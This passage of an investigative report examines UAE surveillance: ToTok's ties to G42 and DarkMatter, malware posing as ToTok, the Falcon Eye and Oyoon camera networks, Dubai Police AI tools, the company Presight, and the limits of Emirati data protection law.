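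Other evidence links ToTok to G42. The app was called Group 42 IM, after G42's full name, before it became ToTok. Ziani's LinkedIn page also listed a job as marketing and communications manager at Group 42, according to Malicious Life. Marczak thought it very unlikely that ToTok was the independent start-up its founders described.

| Company | Connection to ToTok | Connection to the state or DarkMatter |
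|---|---|---|
| Breej Holding | Publisher in Apple's store | Director is apparently Tahnoun's adopted son |
| ToTok Technology Company | Named in security certificates that the app's code used | Marczak places it in Tahnoun's network |
| G42 | The app was first called Group 42 IM | Tahnoun founded and chairs it |
| Pax AI | The Times reported a link | Reported to share premises with an Emirati intelligence agency |
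| Pegasus LLC | Pax AI is reportedly its new name | Former DarkMatter subsidiary |

Pegasus LLC was an Emirati data company with no known link to NSO's Pegasus apart from the name. According to The Wire China, Peng Xiao, a former chief technology officer of the US software company MicroStrategy, became chief executive of Pegasus LLC in 2015, when DarkMatter owned the company. He went on to run G42, which Tahnoun founded in 2018. The chief technology officer of Presight, G42's data-analytics company, had also worked at Pegasus LLC.

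CentrumXP's *Popularny komunikator ToTok okazal sie rzadowym narzedziem szpiegowskim* recounts that the Times tied ToTok to Pax AI, a data-mining company. If Pax AI is Pegasus LLC renamed, a single business passed from DarkMatter into the group around G42. Marczak described such a move more cautiously, saying that G42 "appears" to have received a former DarkMatter unit after Reuters exposed the hacking programme. The renaming is the weakest part of this account, but Xiao's career connects DarkMatter and G42 even without it.

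All this shows that people close to the UAE's national security adviser were behind ToTok. These ties make the founders' claim to have no government links hard to believe, although Ziani may not have known everything about his backers. They also mean that an intelligence service would have had little trouble getting the data, though they do not show that one did.

The only public testimony on that point from inside the company comes from an engineer then working at G42, who told *Wired* that artificial intelligence analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for what the government considered suspicious activity. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* recounted the claim in June 2026. If it is accurate, ToTok collected what Ziani said it did not, and its encryption did not prevent the company from accessing users' chats. The engineer is the only source for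 the claim and is unnamed, and no published documents support it.

G42 declined to comment to The Intercept. In 2023 it had answered questions from The Wire China with a general statement about developing "responsible AI solutions" and working with partners who shared its values. The published part of that reply does not mention ToTok.

### Fake versions and the app's later life

SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, examined ToTok again in an analysis published in January 2025. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) reports that the app collected data that could identify a device, and so might help someone track its owner across apps. The Android version also asked for permission to disable the screen lock. SMEX considered this a security risk, though a calling app may use this permission simply to show incoming calls on a locked phone. SMEX gave ToTok a risk score of 10 out of 22,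 the lowest of the four apps it compared. Botim, which people in the UAE use far more, scored 14.

SMEX also pointed out that the UAE's data protection law, in force since January 2022, does not apply to government bodies that handle personal data. If a state agency received ToTok's records, the law would not protect users from that agency.

By October 2025, someone was using ToTok's name to spread spyware. ESET (2025), a Slovak cybersecurity company, announced that month that it had found two families of Android malware, which it named ProSpy and ToSpy. ProSpy posed as "ToTok Pro" or as an add-on for the encrypted messenger Signal, and ToSpy posed as ToTok itself. Victims had to download them from fake websites, one of which imitated Samsung's app store, and install them by hand.

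Both programs copied contacts and files, and ProSpy took text messages too. ToSpy also looked for ToTok's backup files, which could contain old chats. The fake apps opened the real ToTok, if the phone had it, to avoid suspicion. ESET dated ToSpy to mid-2022 and ProSpy to 2024, and detected ToSpy on a device in the UAE. ESET could not identify who operated either program.

In April 2026, Lookout, working with the digital rights group Access Now, linked the malware to attacks on journalists and opposition politicians in Egypt and on other activists in the region (*Beyond BITTER*, 2026). Lookout treated ProSpy and ToSpy as one family, whereas ESET had treated them as separate. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacks were probably a hacking-for-hire operation tied to BITTER, a group with suspected links to the Indian government. Lookout does not know who the client was, and neither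 Lookout nor ESET connects the malware to the UAE government or to ToTok's owners.

ToTok was no longer in the main app stores, but people could still get it in 2025. ESET's technical report describes how ProSpy sent victims to the official ToTok download page, and shows the real app installed beside the fake one, although ESET's announcement calls ToTok "discontinued". CyberScoop's *Android spyware disguised as legitimate messaging apps targets UAE victims, researchers reveal* wrongly dates the app's effective end to 2020.

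ToTok's status in late 2026 is less clear. It was no longer in Huawei's app store by the time of ESET's report. Khaleej Times has listed it among 17 calling apps that the regulator permits, but Tabrez's *All the voice, video calling apps you can use in the UAE*, a Gulf News guide published in September 2022 and since updated, lists 15 apps and omits ToTok. The newest fake "ToTok Pro" in Lookout's collection dates from February 2026, so the attackers apparently still expected people to want the app, whether or not its calls still worked.

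## City cameras and AI policing in Abu Dhabi and Dubai

Unlike spyware and ToTok, which work through people's phones, city cameras capture anyone who walks or drives past. The Emirati authorities announced their camera systems, so their existence is not in dispute, but it is much less clear how well they work and what the police do with the results. Abu Dhabi's system is called Falcon Eye, and Dubai Police run a separate programme called Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes".

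### From camera to patrol

Both cities send live video from many cameras to a control centre, where software looks for things the police want to know about. Number plates are easy to check because the software can read the characters and look them up in a watchlist of wanted plates or faces.

Faces are harder to match because two pictures of the same person are never identical. Face recognition software usually turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from watchlist photographs, and scores how similar they are. If a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the control centre gets an alert. An officer can then compare the two pictures and decide whether to send a patrol. A lower threshold flags more wanted people, but also more people who aren't on the watchlist.

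The cameras can also be used without a watchlist. Software can flag an illegally parked car or a street fight without identifying anyone. If the system keeps its footage, police can search it using a person's photograph to find where that person has been.

### Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Monitoring and Control Centre, then chaired by the emirate's police chief, announced the Falcon Eye camera system on 13 July 2016. According to the state news agency, WAM (2016), the system covered Abu Dhabi city, its international airport, the main islands, Bani Yas and Musaffah. It linked thousands of street cameras with thousands more at important buildings and facilities, and gave operators "smart warnings" about incidents.

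Most of the uses in the announcement concerned traffic, such as illegal parking and driving on the hard shoulder. But the centre also planned to monitor "human assemblies in non-dedicated areas", which could mean anything from a crowd blocking a pavement to a protest. The UAE government's web page on police technology mentions the traffic uses but not the assemblies.

The centre used face and number plate recognition and drew on more than 45,000 sensors across the emirate, according to a case study for customers by FLIR, a US company that supplied its video management software. The launch announcement did not mention face recognition. FLIR was advertising its own work, but it had little reason to invent a basic function of a client's system. The centre had upgraded to a new version of the software in June 2017. One of the centre's managers said it had used FLIR's product for six years, so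 parts of the network are older than the 2016 launch.

It is less certain who built the rest. Before the launch, Middle East Eye's *Falcon Eye* described three deals worth $600 million, announced in February 2011, to give local law enforcement a network of sensors with a single command system. The investigation attributed the project to two Emirati companies and AGT, a Swiss-based company owned by the Israeli businessman Mati Kochavi. AGT's involvement was politically sensitive because the UAE did not recognise Israel at the time.

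The 2011 announcement did not name AGT. Middle East Eye relied on anonymous sources and on the LinkedIn profile of a former AGT vice-president, who wrote that he had directed work on an Abu Dhabi city surveillance project with more than 500 cameras and other devices. He left in July 2008, more than two years before the deals, so his profile is evidence that AGT was involved at an earlier stage, but not of who won the 2011 contract. None of the three companies answered Middle East Eye's questions.

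By the time of the launch, Middle East Eye's *Abu Dhabi announces launch of Israeli-installed mass surveillance system* stated as fact that AGT had won the $600 million contract, although the article also credits the two Emirati partners. AGT's share of the $600 million is unknown, but it probably did work on Abu Dhabi's security systems, since an Emirati newspaper reported a separate $816 million contract in 2008.

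One of the anonymous sources also claimed that "every person is monitored from the moment they leave their doorstep", with their behaviour recorded and archived. This claim goes well beyond what the centre or FLIR has described. A network of this size could track many people in public places, but only this source says it tracks everyone.

### Oyoon in Dubai

Dubai Police announced the Oyoon camera programme in January 2018, ahead of Expo 2020. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the force planned to add tens of thousands of cameras over two years. The cameras would recognise faces, read number plates and send the data to the police operations room. Some would have loudspeakers to warn people trying to steal something that the police were watching.

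The plan depended on linking cameras that others already owned. Public partners included the roads, electricity and telecommunications authorities, and private partners included the property developers Nakheel, Meraas and Dubai Properties Group. A camera that a developer had installed to protect a shopping area could become part of a police network without any visible change.

A year later, a police officer told a conference that the network included 5,000 cameras in the metro and thousands more around the city. Police could track a suspect by uploading a mugshot. Gulf News (2019), which reported the remarks, also lists the State Security Agency among the members of the Oyoon committee. This gives an intelligence agency a role in a project that the police present as a matter of crime and traffic, although a seat on the committee does not prove that the agency can search the footage.

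The network appears to have grown a great deal since. Gulf News' *In Pictures*, a photo feature with police statistics from the first half of 2021, put the number of cameras at nearly 300,000. It attributed all of them to the police, but given the original plan, the total may well include other bodies' cameras. It is also unclear how many can recognise faces, since a camera pointing down at a junction may be useful only for reading plates.

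### Testing the police figures

The officer who spoke in 2019 credited face recognition with the arrest of 319 suspects across Dubai in 2018. Yet a single Dubai police station had claimed 541 by October of that year. Both figures cannot be right if they count the same thing. The station may have included people whom officers found through number plates or ordinary footage, or it may have counted over a longer period. Without definitions, neither figure reliably measures how many arrests the software led to.

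Even if the count of 319 arrests is correct, it does not show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, how many the courts convicted, or how many other people officers stopped by mistake.

A claimed 25 percent fall in crime has the same problem. Crime figures also change with the number of patrols, the population, the economy and people's willingness to report crime. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the cameras caused the fall. That would require comparing areas that got cameras with similar areas that did not, or at least looking at the trend before the cameras were installed.

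The mistaken stops are the hardest part to judge, because rare targets make even good software produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that cameras check one million faces and ten of them belong to wanted people. Suppose also that the software wrongly matches 0.1 percent of the others to somebody on the watchlist:

- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.
- Correct alerts: at most 10.
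- Share of alerts that are correct: 10 out of about 1,010, or roughly 1 percent.

If facial recognition software scanned a million people, ten of them wanted, and correctly cleared 99.9 percent of the others, about 99 of every 100 alerts would point to the wrong person. A stricter threshold that cut the false-match rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent would reduce false alerts from about 1,000 to about 100, but it would probably also miss some of the ten wanted people.

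The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. If the software compares each face with 1,000 photographs, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 0.1 percent of faces will trigger a false alert. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. Adding people to a watchlist therefore raises the chance of a false match for everyone who walks past the cameras, including people with no connection to any case.

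If an officer checks the alerts and rejects nearly all the false ones, they mostly waste time, but if patrols act on alerts directly, a thousand innocent people get stopped. The police gave no error rate with the 2018 arrest figures, and Abu Dhabi gave none when it launched Falcon Eye. It is unclear whether any Emirati force publishes one elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell which outcome is closer to what happens without a false-match rate, a miss rate and the number of people stopped.

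### Dubai's newer tools

Dubai Police announced many uses of AI in 2026, some for surveillance and others for office work. In September the force reported that it had deployed 36 "robots". *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots as AI expands across operations* (Borbon, 2026) indicates that these are robotic process automation software, which carries out repetitive computer tasks.

Dubai Police's June plan involves AI agents, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own. The force's new digital council reviewed a target of turning half of "government processes" into self-executing operations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Police maps out AI‑driven digital transformation plan* (2026). The council also discussed automating field operations, but it did not say which processes would make up the half, so the target is easy to misread. A software error in issuing a certificate would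 have very different consequences from one in choosing whom to stop.

The DPR2, by contrast, is a real robot, a driverless electric vehicle that Dubai Police developed with a company called Micropolis and showed in November at the World Police Summit, a trade event in Dubai. According to *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (Ali, 2026), it can recognise wanted faces and plates and detect knives, fights and thefts. It then alerts the operations room, where officers decide what to do. The police intend it particularly for residential neighbourhoods, so it could bring face recognition to streets with few fixed cameras. However, an exhibition stand is a poor test, because spotting a staged fight is much easier than telling a real one from teenagers playing around.

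At the same event the police demonstrated a mapping system that directs patrols. It plots emergency reports as they arrive, works out the fastest routes and suggests which neighbouring patrol should cover an area when its own patrol is busy. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) reports that the system uses about five years of operational data and supports a target of reaching emergencies within three minutes.

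This system also identifies crime hotspots, a mild form of predictive policing because it forecasts where trouble is likely without singling out individuals. The usual worry about such forecasts is that extra patrols find extra offences, which then justify more patrols. This effect should be weaker here as long as the data come mainly from calls for help, and stronger if the police add offences that patrols discover.

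The authorities have more ambitious plans. The University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government wrote in a March 2026 overview of AI in the Emirati justice system that the UAE intends to use AI to detect patterns that point to crime before it happens, with prosecutors helping to design the algorithms. Emirates 24/7 reported in *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040* (2026) that in October Dubai Police published an outlook to 2040 that includes autonomous patrols and "proactive security sensing". These are intentions, and "proactive security sensing" could mean almost anything.

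### Presight

In Abu Dhabi, Presight, the data-analytics arm of G42, now sells AI to the police. Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements* (2023), which Deloitte audited, names G42 as the company's parent and controlling party and adds that an entity owned by the Abu Dhabi government holds part of G42.

Presight listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in March 2023 and raised about $496 million, according to Presight (2023). In June 2024 G42 agreed to transfer 4 percent of Presight to ADNOC, the state oil company, as part of an energy deal described in Morgan Lewis' *Presight AI Holding plc Partners with ADNOC and G42* (2024). Varghese, in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to sell $100 million stake in Presight AI*, reports a further sale that would reduce G42's holding from 70.5 to about 68.5 percent. G42 would still control Presight, which in August 2026 described itself to investors as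 "a G42 company" (Presight, 2026).

It is harder to establish whether Presight descends from Pax AI, the data company that reporters tied to ToTok. The accounts show that on 1 January 2021, Presight's businesses took over projects with net assets of $114.9 million from a sister company for a nominal price. Presight identifies the seller only as "an entity under common control", which could describe any company under G42, so the transfer is compatible with descent from Pax AI but does not prove it. The stronger link is that Presight's chief technology officer had worked at Pegasus LLC, reportedly Pax AI's earlier name.

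Presight's accounts show that $347.9 million of its $422.6 million in revenue in 2022, or 82 percent, came from related parties, a category that includes the Abu Dhabi government and other companies in the group. One subsidiary lists installing and maintaining surveillance systems among its activities, but Presight does not report revenue from that work separately.

In 2025 Presight launched its AI-Policing Suite, five modules that combine generative AI, software agents and image analysis, according to *Presight unveils AI-Policing Suite at Dubai summit* (Middle East AI News, 2025). One module detects traffic violations. Another monitors data from connected devices for anything unusual in public places (Presight, 2025). The company also signed an agreement with Abu Dhabi Police to integrate the suite into the force's operations, and it named the force as a client on an earnings call in February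 2026 (Presight, 2026). Presight is therefore a police supplier, but this does not establish that its software runs on Falcon Eye's cameras.

Presight reported that international revenue rose 130 percent in 2025 to more than a billion dirhams (about $272 million), roughly a third of its total revenue. In its 2025 results, it credited the year's growth partly to multi-year projects in Jordan, Kazakhstan and Albania. Presight's *Company Overview* lists 17 countries outside the UAE, eight of them in Africa. These figures cover everything Presight sells, including products for energy and finance, so they don't show how much surveillance technology it exports.

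### Safety, privacy and the law

Officials say the cameras make people safer. Dubai Police said in 2018 that Oyoon would prevent crime, reduce road deaths and let officers respond to incidents before anyone reported them. Gulf News reported that patrols in Dubai took an average of 2.33 minutes to reach the most serious emergencies in the first half of 2021, against a target of six. But that figure reflects the whole service, including the number of patrol cars and where they wait, and the police have not separated out what the cameras contributed.

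The objection is that the same tools work as well against critics as against thieves. A system that finds wanted people will find anyone the police add to its list, and the UAE has imprisoned people such as Ahmed Mansoor for peaceful speech. An alert about an unauthorised gathering could bring help to people in a dangerous crowd, or let police stop a demonstration before it starts. Technical safeguards would help little, because even perfectly accurate software could do harm if the police put critics on the list.

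Emirati law does little to limit this. The Oxford overview found no binding law on the use of AI in criminal proceedings as of March 2026. The government has issued non-binding AI principles that call for human oversight and for humans to make the final decision.

The 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions about them and learn that such decisions have been made, but it exempts government bodies, including the police. The same exemption would cover any ToTok records in state hands. A developer that runs cameras in a shopping area may therefore have duties over its own recordings, while the copy that reaches Dubai Police falls outside the law. Someone the police stopped after a false match could not use the law to find out why.

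The evidence above concerns what the systems permit, and neither Middle East Eye's investigation nor the Oxford overview documents a case in which Emirati police used camera data to track or punish a dissident. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because the police choose which successes to announce, courts have tried prominent critics in closed hearings, and a person arrested after a camera alert might never learn about the alert.

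A political blogger in Kazakhstan said police stopped him after face recognition identified him as a "civil activist". The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 15* recounts the case and warns that one regime's surveillance technology can easily become another's. Presight works in Kazakhstan, but the blogger's account does not show that its software played any part in the stop. The case does show that a government can put activists on a watchlist and have officers act on a match, which is the use critics fear in the UAE.
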